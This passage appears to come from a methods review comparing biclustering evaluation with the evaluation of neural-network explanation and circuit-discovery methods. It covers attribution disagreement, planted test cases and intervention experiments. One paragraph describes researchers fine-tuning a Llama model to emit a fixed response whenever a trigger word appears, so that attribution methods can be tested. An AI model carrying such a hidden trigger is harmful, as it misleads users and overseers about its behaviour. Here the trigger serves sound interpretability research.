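With real data, Padilha and Campello checked the biclusters against gene annotations. Suppose the matrix has N genes, of which K have a certain function, and the bicluster has n genes, of which k have it. The hypergeometric test gives the probability of at least k such genes in a random set of n:

p = Σ_{i=k}^{min(n,K)} C(K, i) C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n)

For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 genes take part in cell division, and a bicluster of 20 genes contains five of them. A random set of 20 would contain one on average, and the p-value for five or more is about 0.002. However, databases list thousands of functions, and an analyst who tested 1,000 of them could expect about two p-values this low by chance.

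Padilha and Campello therefore adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. They called a bicluster enriched if its best adjusted p-value was below 0.05. These are the totals for some of the algorithms over 27 gene expression data sets, using the Gene Ontology:

| Algorithm | Biclusters | Enriched | Share enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
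| Plaid | 146 | 146 | 100% |
| ISA | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| FABIA | 1,026 | 846 | 82% |
| OPSM | 114 | 78 | 68% |
| SAMBA | 259 | 170 | 66% |
| LAS | 197 | 101 | 51% |
| Spectral | 5,000 | 1,912 | 38% |
| Cheng and Church | 2,700 | 532 | 20% |

Plaid had the highest share of enriched biclusters, but Spectral had the largest number. Padilha and Campello also compared the algorithms in pairs, counting how often each one's biclusters had the better p-value. OPSM, SAMBA and LAS did best by that count, although only about half of LAS's biclusters were enriched.

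Size may explain some of this. Suppose another bicluster has 200 genes, 25 of which take part in cell division. That is 12.5%, half the proportion in the first bicluster, but p is about 0.000001. A larger set can give stronger evidence that the excess is not due to luck, even when the association is weaker. OPSM found a few biclusters with p-values below 10⁻⁵⁰, usually with only two to four conditions. With two conditions, about half of all unrelated genes will rise from the first to the second, so such a bicluster can easily be large.

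Plaid had a perfect share, but it found no biclusters in two of the 27 data sets. Its share fell to 63% on KEGG, a database of biological pathways.

Castanho and colleagues object that this kind of evidence applies only to gene expression data, so it can't be used to check biclusters found in a table of customers or brain scans. They also object that it ignores the conditions. This matters for OPSM's best biclusters, which have two or three conditions, because even a p-value of 10⁻⁵⁰ is no evidence that those conditions belong together.

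One can check the conditions separately if there is outside information about them. In *Biclustering Methods*, Oghabian, Kilpinen and colleagues (2014) measured how well the samples in each bicluster matched one tissue, using 228 samples from five healthy tissues, including liver and muscle. They combined this with gene annotations and a database of tissue-specific genes. After comparing 13 biclustering and two clustering methods, they concluded that methods such as Plaid and SAMBA are useful if there are enough well-defined samples.

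Padilha and Campello made a similar check with 35 cancer data sets, and MSSRCC and Spectral did best. Both put every sample into a group, whereas the other algorithms may leave samples out. The scoring treated each omitted sample as a separate group, which probably lowered the other algorithms' scores.

### How often explanation methods disagree

No independent catalogue lists what each part of a neural network does, so people can often only compare explanations with one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what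 order and with what sign.

Krishna and colleagues developed measures based on these habits. Here are two invented explanations of a refused loan. A plus sign means that the feature counted towards refusal.

| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt (+) | Debt (+) |
| 2 | Income (−) | Income (+) |
| 3 | Late payments (+) | Time in job (−) |
| 4 | Age (+) | Late payments (+) |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, which is 0.75 here. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that also have the same rank (debt and income), so it is 0.5. Sign agreement counts the shared features with the same sign (debt and late payments) and is also 0.5. Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign, which only debt has, so it is 0.25. Two other measures compare the order of any features the user cares about, one by rank correlation and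 the other by the share of pairs in the same order.

They applied these measures to six methods. Two of them, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the input many times and fit a simple linear model to the outputs. The other four use gradients:

- The plain gradient.
- Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.
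- Integrated Gradients, which averages it along a straight line from a reference input to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.

On news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 when the features were regions of the image, but the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over single pixels was 0.001.

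Some of the higher agreement scores are less impressive than they look. One data set, about criminal defendants, had only seven features, and the measures used the top five. Two lists of five features chosen from the same seven must share at least three, and two random lists share 71% of their features on average. As with biclusters, an agreement score means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance.

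Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they decide between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanation methods still disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares LIME with SHAP on a model of credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh for SHAP. Results can also vary within a single method. In *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026) covered up one region of a radar image at a time and recorded how a flood-detection network's prediction changed. Changing the size or shape of the regions, or what replaced them, could produce contradictory maps of which regions mattered. The replacement matters particularly in radar images because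 their pixel values have a physical meaning. Calm water usually looks dark, so blacking out a field could make it look flooded.

Faithfulness scores may not settle such disputes, since the scores can disagree as well, as Shanklin and colleagues showed.

### When both explanations are right

Two algorithms can give different results that are both correct. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one feature and the output f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 the output is 0.993, but the curve has almost levelled off, so the gradient is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients, with 0 as the reference, gives 0.993. The gradient shows that a small change in the feature would hardly affect the output, while Integrated Gradients shows that the feature accounts for nearly all of it.

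Features that vary together cause another harmless disagreement. Suppose two thermometers always agree, and a model outputs the first one's reading and ignores the second. Both readings average 0 but are now 1. Calculating a Shapley value requires deciding what the model would do if a reading were missing. Replacing the missing reading with a typical value, regardless of the other thermometer, gives attributions of 1 and 0. Inferring it from the other thermometer gives 0.5 and 0.5. The first result shows which thermometer the model uses, and the second shows that either reading is enough to predict the output.

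*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to this choice and to how methods handle interactions between features. It then looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a reference input and the other basic choices. They recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing how they treat missing features, and then checking that each used enough samples. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks would count as real.

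This is good practice, but I think the conclusion goes slightly too far. For the smoke alarm with two interchangeable detectors, occlusion gives the first detector 0 and Shapley values give it 1/3. Both methods are correct, but they would give the same numbers if the alarm just added up the contributions of its parts, so the difference shows that the parts interact. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this, since disagreement was similar or stronger for a neural network than for logistic regression, a much simpler model.

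### From agreement to truth

Suppose three methods each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model uses a person's age, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

This gain depends entirely on how the errors coincide.

| How the errors fall | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| No two methods are ever wrong together | 100% |
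| Errors are independent | 78.4% |
| All three are wrong together | 70% |
| Whenever one is wrong, exactly one other is too | 55% |

In the last row, each pair of methods is wrong together in 15% of cases. Each method is still wrong in 30% of cases, but the majority is wrong in 45%, so a vote is less accurate than any single method.

Independence doesn't help if the methods are usually wrong. If three independent methods are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. A method that does well on average can still do this badly on one kind of case, as most biclustering algorithms did on scaling patterns.

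How often methods agree is not a reliable sign of their quality either. Three independent methods that are each right 90% of the time will be unanimous in 73% of cases, and 99.9% of their unanimous answers will be right. Three methods that are each right only 70% of the time can be unanimous just as often, if a shared assumption makes them all give the same answer in 57% of cases and they are independent in the rest. But then only 75% of their unanimous answers will be right.

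To tell these situations apart, one needs to know either the correct answers in some test cases or something about how the methods work.

### Attribution methods with shared assumptions

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that four attribution methods are equivalent, or approximate one another, under certain conditions. The four are gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT (Rescale). The last two pass credit backwards through the network.

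A small example shows what this means for a vote. Suppose a fraud detector has the output

f = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ is the evidence for fraud and x₂ is the evidence against it. For one payment x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 2, so the output is 0 and there is no warning. Here are the attributions with 0 as the reference for both features:

| Method | Evidence for fraud | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
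| ε-LRP | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Four of the algorithms find that the evidence against fraud has no effect, and two find that it does. The majority result is wrong, because removing this evidence would raise the output to 1 and the detector would give a warning.

The first four methods are effectively the same method here. The formula has no constant term, so doubling both inputs doubles the output, and the gradient is the same everywhere on the line from the reference to the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along that line, so the average equals the gradient at the input. Sarpong and Commey note that ε-LRP reduces to gradient × input in any network that has no constant terms and uses only max(0, ·) units.

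The zeros are consistent with an output of 0, but they don't show that one feature is cancelling the other. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) argues that gradient-based methods generally fail to capture such conflicts accurately. Adding more of these methods to the vote would therefore probably make the wrong answer look more certain.

Other agreements are also less informative than they seem. If KernelSHAP uses every possible subset of features and solves its equations exactly, it gives the exact Shapley values. Comparing the two is a useful test of the software, but it can't reveal problems with Shapley values, because both would share them. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with Integrated Gradients, but the second method in each pair is an averaged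 version of the same calculation as the first.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods from different families, including LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients, all approximate the model near the input with a simpler function. They differ in which altered inputs count as near and in how they measure the error, which explains much of their disagreement. The paper also proves that no method is best for every choice of nearby inputs. Because all eight rely on a simple approximation, they could all fail on a model that no such function describes, such as the smoke alarm.

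Agreement between a gradient-based method and one that removes features is stronger evidence than agreement between two gradient-based methods, but it is still not independent confirmation.

Researchers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the amount of disagreement between explanation methods can be adjusted. This could be convenient for a company that has to give its customers one consistent explanation. But if a model was trained to make the methods agree, their agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

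### Combining explanations

Some researchers combine the explanations instead of choosing between them. *MESD* (2026) rescales the attributions φ⁽ᵉ⁾ from each method e and takes a weighted average:

φ_ens = Σ_e w_e φ⁽ᵉ⁾

The weights are positive or zero and add up to 1. The user can set them directly or base them on how reliable each method is. *WISCA* (2025) uses a more elaborate formula, which reduces the influence of attributions that differ widely.

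Averaging the results of different methods makes sense if they are noisy estimates of the same quantity, but if the methods measure different quantities, the average may not measure anything in particular. For the smoke alarm, occlusion gives (0, 0, 0.5) and Shapley values give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Their average, without rescaling, is (0.17, 0.17, 0.42). Occlusion correctly predicts that removing the booster lowers the output by 0.5, and Shapley values correctly add up to the whole output of 1. The average gives 0.42 for the booster instead of 0.5, and its values add up to 0.75 instead of 1. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* makes the same objection to averaging the rankings from SHAP and LIME, and calls the result "not the consensus of anything".

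Voting has a similar limitation. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) collects many explanations written by language models, breaks them into single claims and keeps those that more than half of the explanations support. The majority view becomes more stable as the collection grows, until more explanations make no difference. But if 60% of the explanations the procedure could generate contain the same mistake, a larger collection makes that mistake more likely to survive.

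Averaging over models is easier to justify. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) proposes training many models independently and averaging their attributions, so that arbitrary choices cancel out. If half the models rely on one of two thermometers and half on the other, the average gives both equal importance. This describes the data reasonably well but is wrong about every model.

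The average of several models' explanations correctly describes the combined model that averages their predictions, at least for some methods. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) shows that this holds exactly for Integrated Gradients, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. It does not hold for the non-linear importance measures that are the paper's main subject, so for those it matters whether one combines the models or the explanations.

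An alternative from biclustering is to group similar results while keeping each one. Castanho and colleagues describe a study that used hierarchical clustering to group biclusters into "meta-biclusters", as part of predicting how patients with multiple sclerosis would respond to a drug. An analyst could group the output of several algorithms in the same way, then see which algorithms contributed to each group and where their results differ.

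*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether combining methods helps to find circuits. It combines four methods that score every connection in a language model. Three are fast approximations of the same quantity, the effect of replacing the signal along one connection. The fourth, edge pruning, is slower and learns which connections to keep, starting from the scores of one of the fast methods. The tests used GPT-2 small and a small Qwen model, on tasks such as working out that John gave the apple to Mary.

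One measure, the circuit performance ratio, compares the circuit's preference for the right answer with the full model's, over a range of circuit sizes. The other, the circuit–model distance, measures how far the circuit's preference is from the model's. These are the averages over three combinations of model and task:

| Method | Performance ratio (higher is better) | Distance from the model (lower is better) |
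|---|---|---|
| Best single fast method | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of the three fast methods | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning, started from a fast method | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging the three related methods did not change the mean performance ratio. It raised the ratio on two of the tests and lowered it on the third, from 1.15 to 0.79. Including edge pruning in the average helped, as one would expect if a different kind of method makes different errors. Edge pruning reached 1.75 on its own, so two thirds of the improvement came from edge pruning itself and one third from combining it with the other methods.

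Mondorf and colleagues say that the combined approach identifies circuits more precisely. The performance ratio is poor evidence for this, because a ratio above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Such a circuit probably omits components that work against the right answer, even though they are part of how the model behaves. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on the competition, suggests that the distance may be more useful when the aim is to explain the model's full algorithm. On that measure, the combination of all four methods only equalled the best single method, although that method's distance of 0.03 left little room for improvement.

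Another team did especially well on the distance metric without combining different methods. They repeated the scoring on resampled prompts and discarded connections whose effect was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Arad and colleagues suggest this may have made the circuits behave more like the whole model.

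## Building networks with known mechanisms and intervening on real ones

Researchers can measure how often a method is right by testing it on cases with known answers. Bioinformaticians make such cases by planting biclusters in artificial data. Neural network researchers can build or train a network with a chosen mechanism. They can also intervene on a real network.

### Planted biclusters

*G-bic* (Castanho, Lobo and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that makes artificial matrices for testing biclustering algorithms. The user first chooses the size of the matrix and the distribution of the background values, then the number, size and coherence model of the biclusters. Where biclusters overlap, the program can add, multiply or average their values, or keep only the last one. It can then add missing values, small deviations and larger errors. It saves the matrix with a list of the planted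 biclusters, so anyone can score an algorithm with an external measure.

Without a shared generator, researchers usually made their own test data, which tended to favour their own algorithm. FABIA's software package, for example, includes a generator that uses the same model as FABIA.

Padilha and Campello left a widely used collection of matrices out of their comparison for a similar reason. Its artificial model came from a test of a predecessor of ISA, so the planted patterns suited only a few of the algorithms. The distribution of values also had two separate peaks, unlike that of real expression data, and many of the matrices contained only two values before noise was added.

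Suppose a matrix has ones in the planted block and zeros everywhere else. An algorithm that looks for blocks of ones will find the bicluster immediately. But every block of zeros has a mean squared residue of 0, so Cheng and Church's algorithm could return a large piece of the background. That piece would fit the algorithm's coherence model perfectly but fail completely on an external measure, which compares it with the planted block.

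Padilha and Campello's own artificial data avoid this problem but are not very realistic either. Every background value is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, whereas real genes differ in their average activity and are often correlated.

Planted data is hard to make realistic because some of the relevant properties of real data are unknown. An analyst can measure the size of a real matrix and the distribution of its values, but not the number or shape of its true groups. Castanho and colleagues suggest estimating these from earlier studies or by running a biclustering algorithm on the real data. They tried the second approach on a matrix of 660 genes and 180 conditions. They ran BicPAMS once for each of four coherence models and chose the constant biclusters because these had the lowest virtual error. Then they planted 52 constant biclusters, each with about 73 genes and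 four conditions, in an artificial matrix.

The planted biclusters and those from BicPAMS had a similar range of virtual errors, which the researchers take as a sign that the artificial data may resemble the real data. However, this is a comparison with the output of BicPAMS, not with the unknown groups. The researchers had also set four conditions as the minimum for BicPAMS, so this number may reflect the setting more than the genes. If the real data contained larger groups that BicPAMS missed, the artificial data would not contain them, and an algorithm that could find only small groups would look better than it is. Castanho and colleagues warn about this bias and recommend comparing several algorithms or settings, although all four candidates in their example came from BicPAMS.

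### Attribution methods on handmade networks

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built similar tests for feature attribution. They chose the weights of small networks by hand, so that each network follows a simple rule, and paired each network with artificial data. One network adds up its weighted inputs. In another, some features cancel the effect of others. They then measured how far the attributions were from the expected ones. These are some of the mean squared errors, so lower is better:

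| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.175 | 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.352 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |

All four methods pass the easiest test, but none is best on every test. The gradient methods have trouble with cancelling features, as they did with the fraud detector, whose gradient was zero.

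KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same values, so if both used the same baseline, most of the difference between 0.352 and 0.010 must come from sampling error. Lee and colleagues attribute KernelSHAP's errors to its fitting a linear model to nonlinear networks, but that can't be the whole explanation.

Lee and colleagues derived the expected attributions by setting inputs to a baseline, usually 0, and observing the change. Some of the errors in the table may therefore arise because the methods define attribution differently, as with the smoke alarm.

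The tests are good at exposing faulty software. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they have no effect on the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign them no importance, but the version in Captum, a popular library, had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong situation, and correcting this reduced the error to 0.

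Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. On cancelling features, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.060 for the trained networks and 0.175 for the handmade ones. They suspect that training spreads the conflict over many neurons, so the gradient is less often exactly zero. A handmade network can therefore make a method look worse, as well as better, than it would be in practice.

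To test attribution methods on language models, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion weights to give one fixed response whenever a certain trigger word appeared in the prompt. They then measured how much of the attribution fell on that word. The best method, removing one word at a time, gave it only 8%. When the researchers trained a second version to respond to the trigger more reliably, that figure rose to 100%, and the figure for Shapley value sampling rose from 6% to 67%. But this training also made the model worse at other tasks, and so less like an ordinary model.

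### Transformers that contain a known circuit

The same compromise arises with circuits. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the circuit is known exactly. Transformers are the type of network used for most language models. But as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) explain in *InterpBench*, most of the weights and activations in Tracr's transformers are zero, which makes them very unlike trained networks.

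Gupta and colleagues therefore train new transformers to carry out the same programs. Suppose a program counts the letter x in a string and reports whether the count is odd or even. The researchers choose one component of the new transformer to hold the count. For "xaxb" the count is 2, so the answer is "even". They then run the transformer on "xaxb", but give this component the value it has for "xabb", where the count is 1. The same replacement in the original program would change the answer to "odd", so they train the transformer to answer "odd" too.

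This does not stop other components from affecting the answer, so the researchers also replace the values of components outside the circuit and penalise the transformer if its answer changes. They train the transformer until it passes both tests on every example in a validation set. InterpBench contains 86 transformers made this way.

Planting a circuit does not always work. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 further programs and kept only the eight transformers that passed its checks. According to the paper, no established method can obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

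When a network's circuit is known, researchers can see which kinds of mistake a search method makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three methods on 16 InterpBench transformers. Between 72% and 81% of the methods' errors were missed connections, and the rest were wrongly included connections. So, at least for such networks, a method's failure to find a connection is weak evidence that two components do not interact.

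*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that these tests check where a circuit is, but not whether someone has understood what its parts do. It adds a test of explanations, using transformers from InterpBench.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, uses both known circuits and ordinary language models. Arad and colleagues report these results for versions of edge attribution patching (EAP), which include the three fast methods that Mondorf and colleagues combined:

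| Method | Match with the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2 (lower is better) | Distance from Qwen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| EAP, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, signals from a changed prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with Integrated Gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP with Integrated Gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

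The version with average signals is second best at finding the known circuit, but its circuits are by far the worst of the four at reproducing GPT-2. One reason may be that the evaluation replaces everything outside the circuit with signals from a changed prompt, as the other three versions do during their search. Because the two tests rank the methods differently, a researcher's choice of method could depend on which test they used.

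The newer methods in that competition, including the combinations by Mondorf and colleagues, have no score for the known circuit, only results from models whose true circuits are unknown.

In September 2026, Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in *Matryoshka attribution* that their method led MIB with an average performance ratio of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns an order in which to add components, so each larger circuit contains the smaller ones. But the performance ratio rewards circuits for overshooting the model's performance, which Arora and colleagues list as a flaw.

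In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) compared those circuits with circuits found by their own method. The circuits from their method matched the model's behaviour more closely, and disabling them removed more of that behaviour while doing less damage to other tasks. The method with the highest main MIB score is therefore not necessarily the best one for explaining a model.

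### What a pass says about other networks

Failures on designed networks are easier to interpret than passes. If a method assigns no importance to two features that cancel each other in a tiny network, it can make the same mistake in a large one. A bug in the software will affect every network.

Passing a test on a designed network shows that a method can find that kind of mechanism in that kind of network. Even that conclusion requires many test networks, because a method that fails on one in six still has about a 5% chance of passing 16 in a row. More designed networks would reduce this uncertainty, but would not show whether the method works on a network that differs from all of them.

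Each InterpBench transformer performs only one task, so it has too few features to need superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A large language model may use the same neurons for many features. A method could therefore pass on InterpBench and still fail to separate overlapping features in a language model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions similar doubts about whether results from synthetic benchmarks apply to naturally trained transformers.

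Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their transformers were by removing the components that a search method had rejected and measuring how much accuracy fell. Across 11 tasks, their transformers behaved more like ordinarily trained ones than Tracr's compiled transformers did. This is good evidence that they are better substitutes for trained transformers than Tracr's are, but not that they can stand in for a language model.

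Researchers can also plant a circuit inside a real language model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) adds small trainable parts to a model and lets examples of one chosen behaviour change only certain units within them. Any circuit for that behaviour should lie among these units, which the researchers check by switching them off. They still don't know which of the units form the circuit, and some may suppress the behaviour. The test can therefore detect when a method selects units outside this set, but not when it selects the wrong units within it.

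Researchers can reasonably use all these tests to choose a method before applying it to a network whose mechanisms nobody designed. They still need evidence from that network to support the explanation the method produces.

### Changing a part and measuring the output

An expression matrix can show that two genes rise and fall together, but not whether one controls the other or a third gene controls both. To find out, a biologist has to switch off one of the genes in a new experiment. The equivalent experiment on a neural network usually only requires running the program again.

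Suppose one component seems to carry the information that "keys" is plural. A researcher can replace its value with the one it has for "The key to the cabinet", as in a circuit search. They can also ablate the component by setting its value to 0 or to its average, or steer the model by raising or lowering the value by a chosen amount. Each time, they measure the change in how probable the model makes "are" relative to "is".

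Replacement can work in either direction. Let a be the plural prompt, a′ the singular prompt, M the component and Y the preference for "are". Vaidyanathan and colleagues use these two effects:

necessity = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

sufficiency = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

Necessity is the loss of preference when the component receives its singular value in the plural sentence. Sufficiency is the gain when it receives its plural value in the singular sentence. If the first replacement lowers the preference from 4 to 3, and the second raises it from −4 to 2, the necessity is 1 and the sufficiency is 6. The two might differ because a backup component takes over when the tested one is missing.

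GPT-2 has backup attention heads. When it predicts that John gave the apple to Mary, the usual heads copy the right name to the output, and the backups do so mainly when the usual heads are disabled. Replacement alone gave an effect of 0.14 for the usual heads and 0.74 for the backups, so the backups looked more important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then repeated the test while holding various later components at their original values, which kept those components from compensating. The effect was then 1.16 for the usual heads and 0.60 for the backups.

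### SHAP scores and the effects of steering

Interventions can also test explanations that take less computation to produce. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, the October 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, used GPT-2 small, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, and sentences from film reviews. The researchers trained two simple classifiers to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP and other methods to score the features' influence on the classifiers. They then steered 116 features in GPT-2, one at a time, and measured how much this shifted its output toward "wonderful" relative to "awful".

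The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the effects of steering. Bold figures remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Classifier and score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, SHAP | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Linear, the classifier's own weights | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| Small neural network, SHAP | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Small neural network, Integrated Gradients | **0.278** | −0.046 |
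| Small neural network, gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

Even the highest correlation for size, 0.279, means one ranking accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the other. For direction, only the linear classifier's own weights had a correlation that remained significant after correction.

The formula for the linear classifier suggests why. The researchers averaged each feature's SHAP value over many sentences, which gives

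Φ_j = w_j(x̄_j − μ_j)

where w_j is the feature's weight, x̄_j is its average activation in the tested sentences and μ_j is its average in a set of reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the difference between the averages is mostly chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and averages of 0.50 and 0.52. Its SHAP score is −0.04, although increasing the feature always makes the classifier more positive. The sign of the weight is informative, but multiplying it by a nearly random sign destroys that information.

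The correlation with size may also partly reflect each feature's typical activation. The researchers steered features with larger typical activations by larger amounts, and these features also tend to have larger SHAP scores.

This is a good reason not to use averaged SHAP scores to decide which way to steer a feature. It is weaker evidence against SHAP in general, because SHAP explained the classifiers while the interventions tested GPT-2. A classifier may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses, in which case even a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier would be a poor guide to the effects on GPT-2. The researchers chose this test because people usually want such explanations to be about the language model.

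They also made known changes to the text. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP distinguished the features whose activity had changed from the others fairly well, scoring 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, the score was 0.52, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of cases. An attribution for the shortened sentence can easily miss the effect of the deleted word.

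### Different ways to remove a component

Zeroing a component and replacing its value can lead to opposite conclusions. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked a small Qwen model which of two cities was a country's capital. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also passed other common checks. Their individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect, and zeroing them had a similar effect on new questions.

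But when Yavuz gave the neurons the values they had for other capital questions, the preference hardly changed. Those values were nearly the same for every question. They were about 2.5 in size and typically varied by about 0.12. The model depended on a signal from these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that the signal carried information about a particular country. Someone who had only zeroed the neurons could easily have concluded that they stored the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Zeroing can also put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, as blanking out words can.

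*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define such a test:

- the size of the parts, from whole attention heads to single neurons or sparse features
- whether to change a component, a single connection or a longer path
- the new value, such as zero, an average, noise or a value from another prompt
- whether to change it at every word or only at some
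- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The options it gives allow 384 combinations, though some may not be sensible. Any two of the published experiments it compares differ in at least one choice, so their faithfulness scores are not directly comparable.

Some tests are also easier to pass than others. When testing a circuit, many researchers keep all the outgoing connections of each component, including those their search did not select. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this can make a circuit look better than it is, because its components can use the extra connections. A stricter test keeps only the selected connections.

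### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed test, there may be more than one answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to test every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two different algorithms for this are

(A or B) and not (A and B)

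(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both algorithms give the right output for every input, but they use different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues found that both matched the network perfectly, because each algorithm's intermediate steps could be represented by the values of some neurons, and changing those values always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. They also found many circuits that reproduced the network's outputs without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

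One neuron can have two labels. Suppose its value is the number of its two inputs that are 1. Someone who treats any value above 0 as "on" will call it an OR gate, while someone who treats only 2 as "on" will call it an AND gate.

Researchers cannot test every candidate in a large model, but they can look for alternatives. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness strong if two circuits both keep nearly all of the model's accuracy on a task but share few connections.

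Yavuz tested every subset of some small groups of neurons in three language models. One question had the answer "Scar", and answering it required first identifying the main character of *The Lion King*, Simba. Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the model's preferred answer became "Simba". Such a replacement changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 tests with questions of this kind. In 17 of the 28, two sets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

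This can happen without two rival mechanisms. Suppose the effects of the 12 neurons add up, and together they can lower the preference for "Scar" by 6. If the model originally prefers "Scar" by 2, two separate halves with an effect of 3 can each change the answer. If it prefers "Scar" by 4, two separate sets would need a combined effect of more than 8, but only 6 is available. Yavuz found that the effects were roughly additive, although a group's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Separate sets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the original preference was below 4, but in only 4 of 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs further testing.

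Replacing the neurons' values with those from an unrelated question typically removed 85–92% of the preference for the right answer, so much of the effect came from disrupting the original answer rather than from inserting the wrong name.

### Good enough for a purpose

One reply to these problems, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what a model does or helps people control it. People already use biclusters this way. A biologist who uses one to choose twenty genes for an experiment doesn't need to know its exact boundaries, because the experiment will show which genes matter.

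The reply is convincing when several explanations serve the purpose equally well. Anyone who only wants to predict the XOR network's output can use either algorithm. But the algorithms differ on some questions about the network's parts. Only the first has an "A and B" step, and if that step were stuck at 0, the output for two ones would change from 0 to 1.

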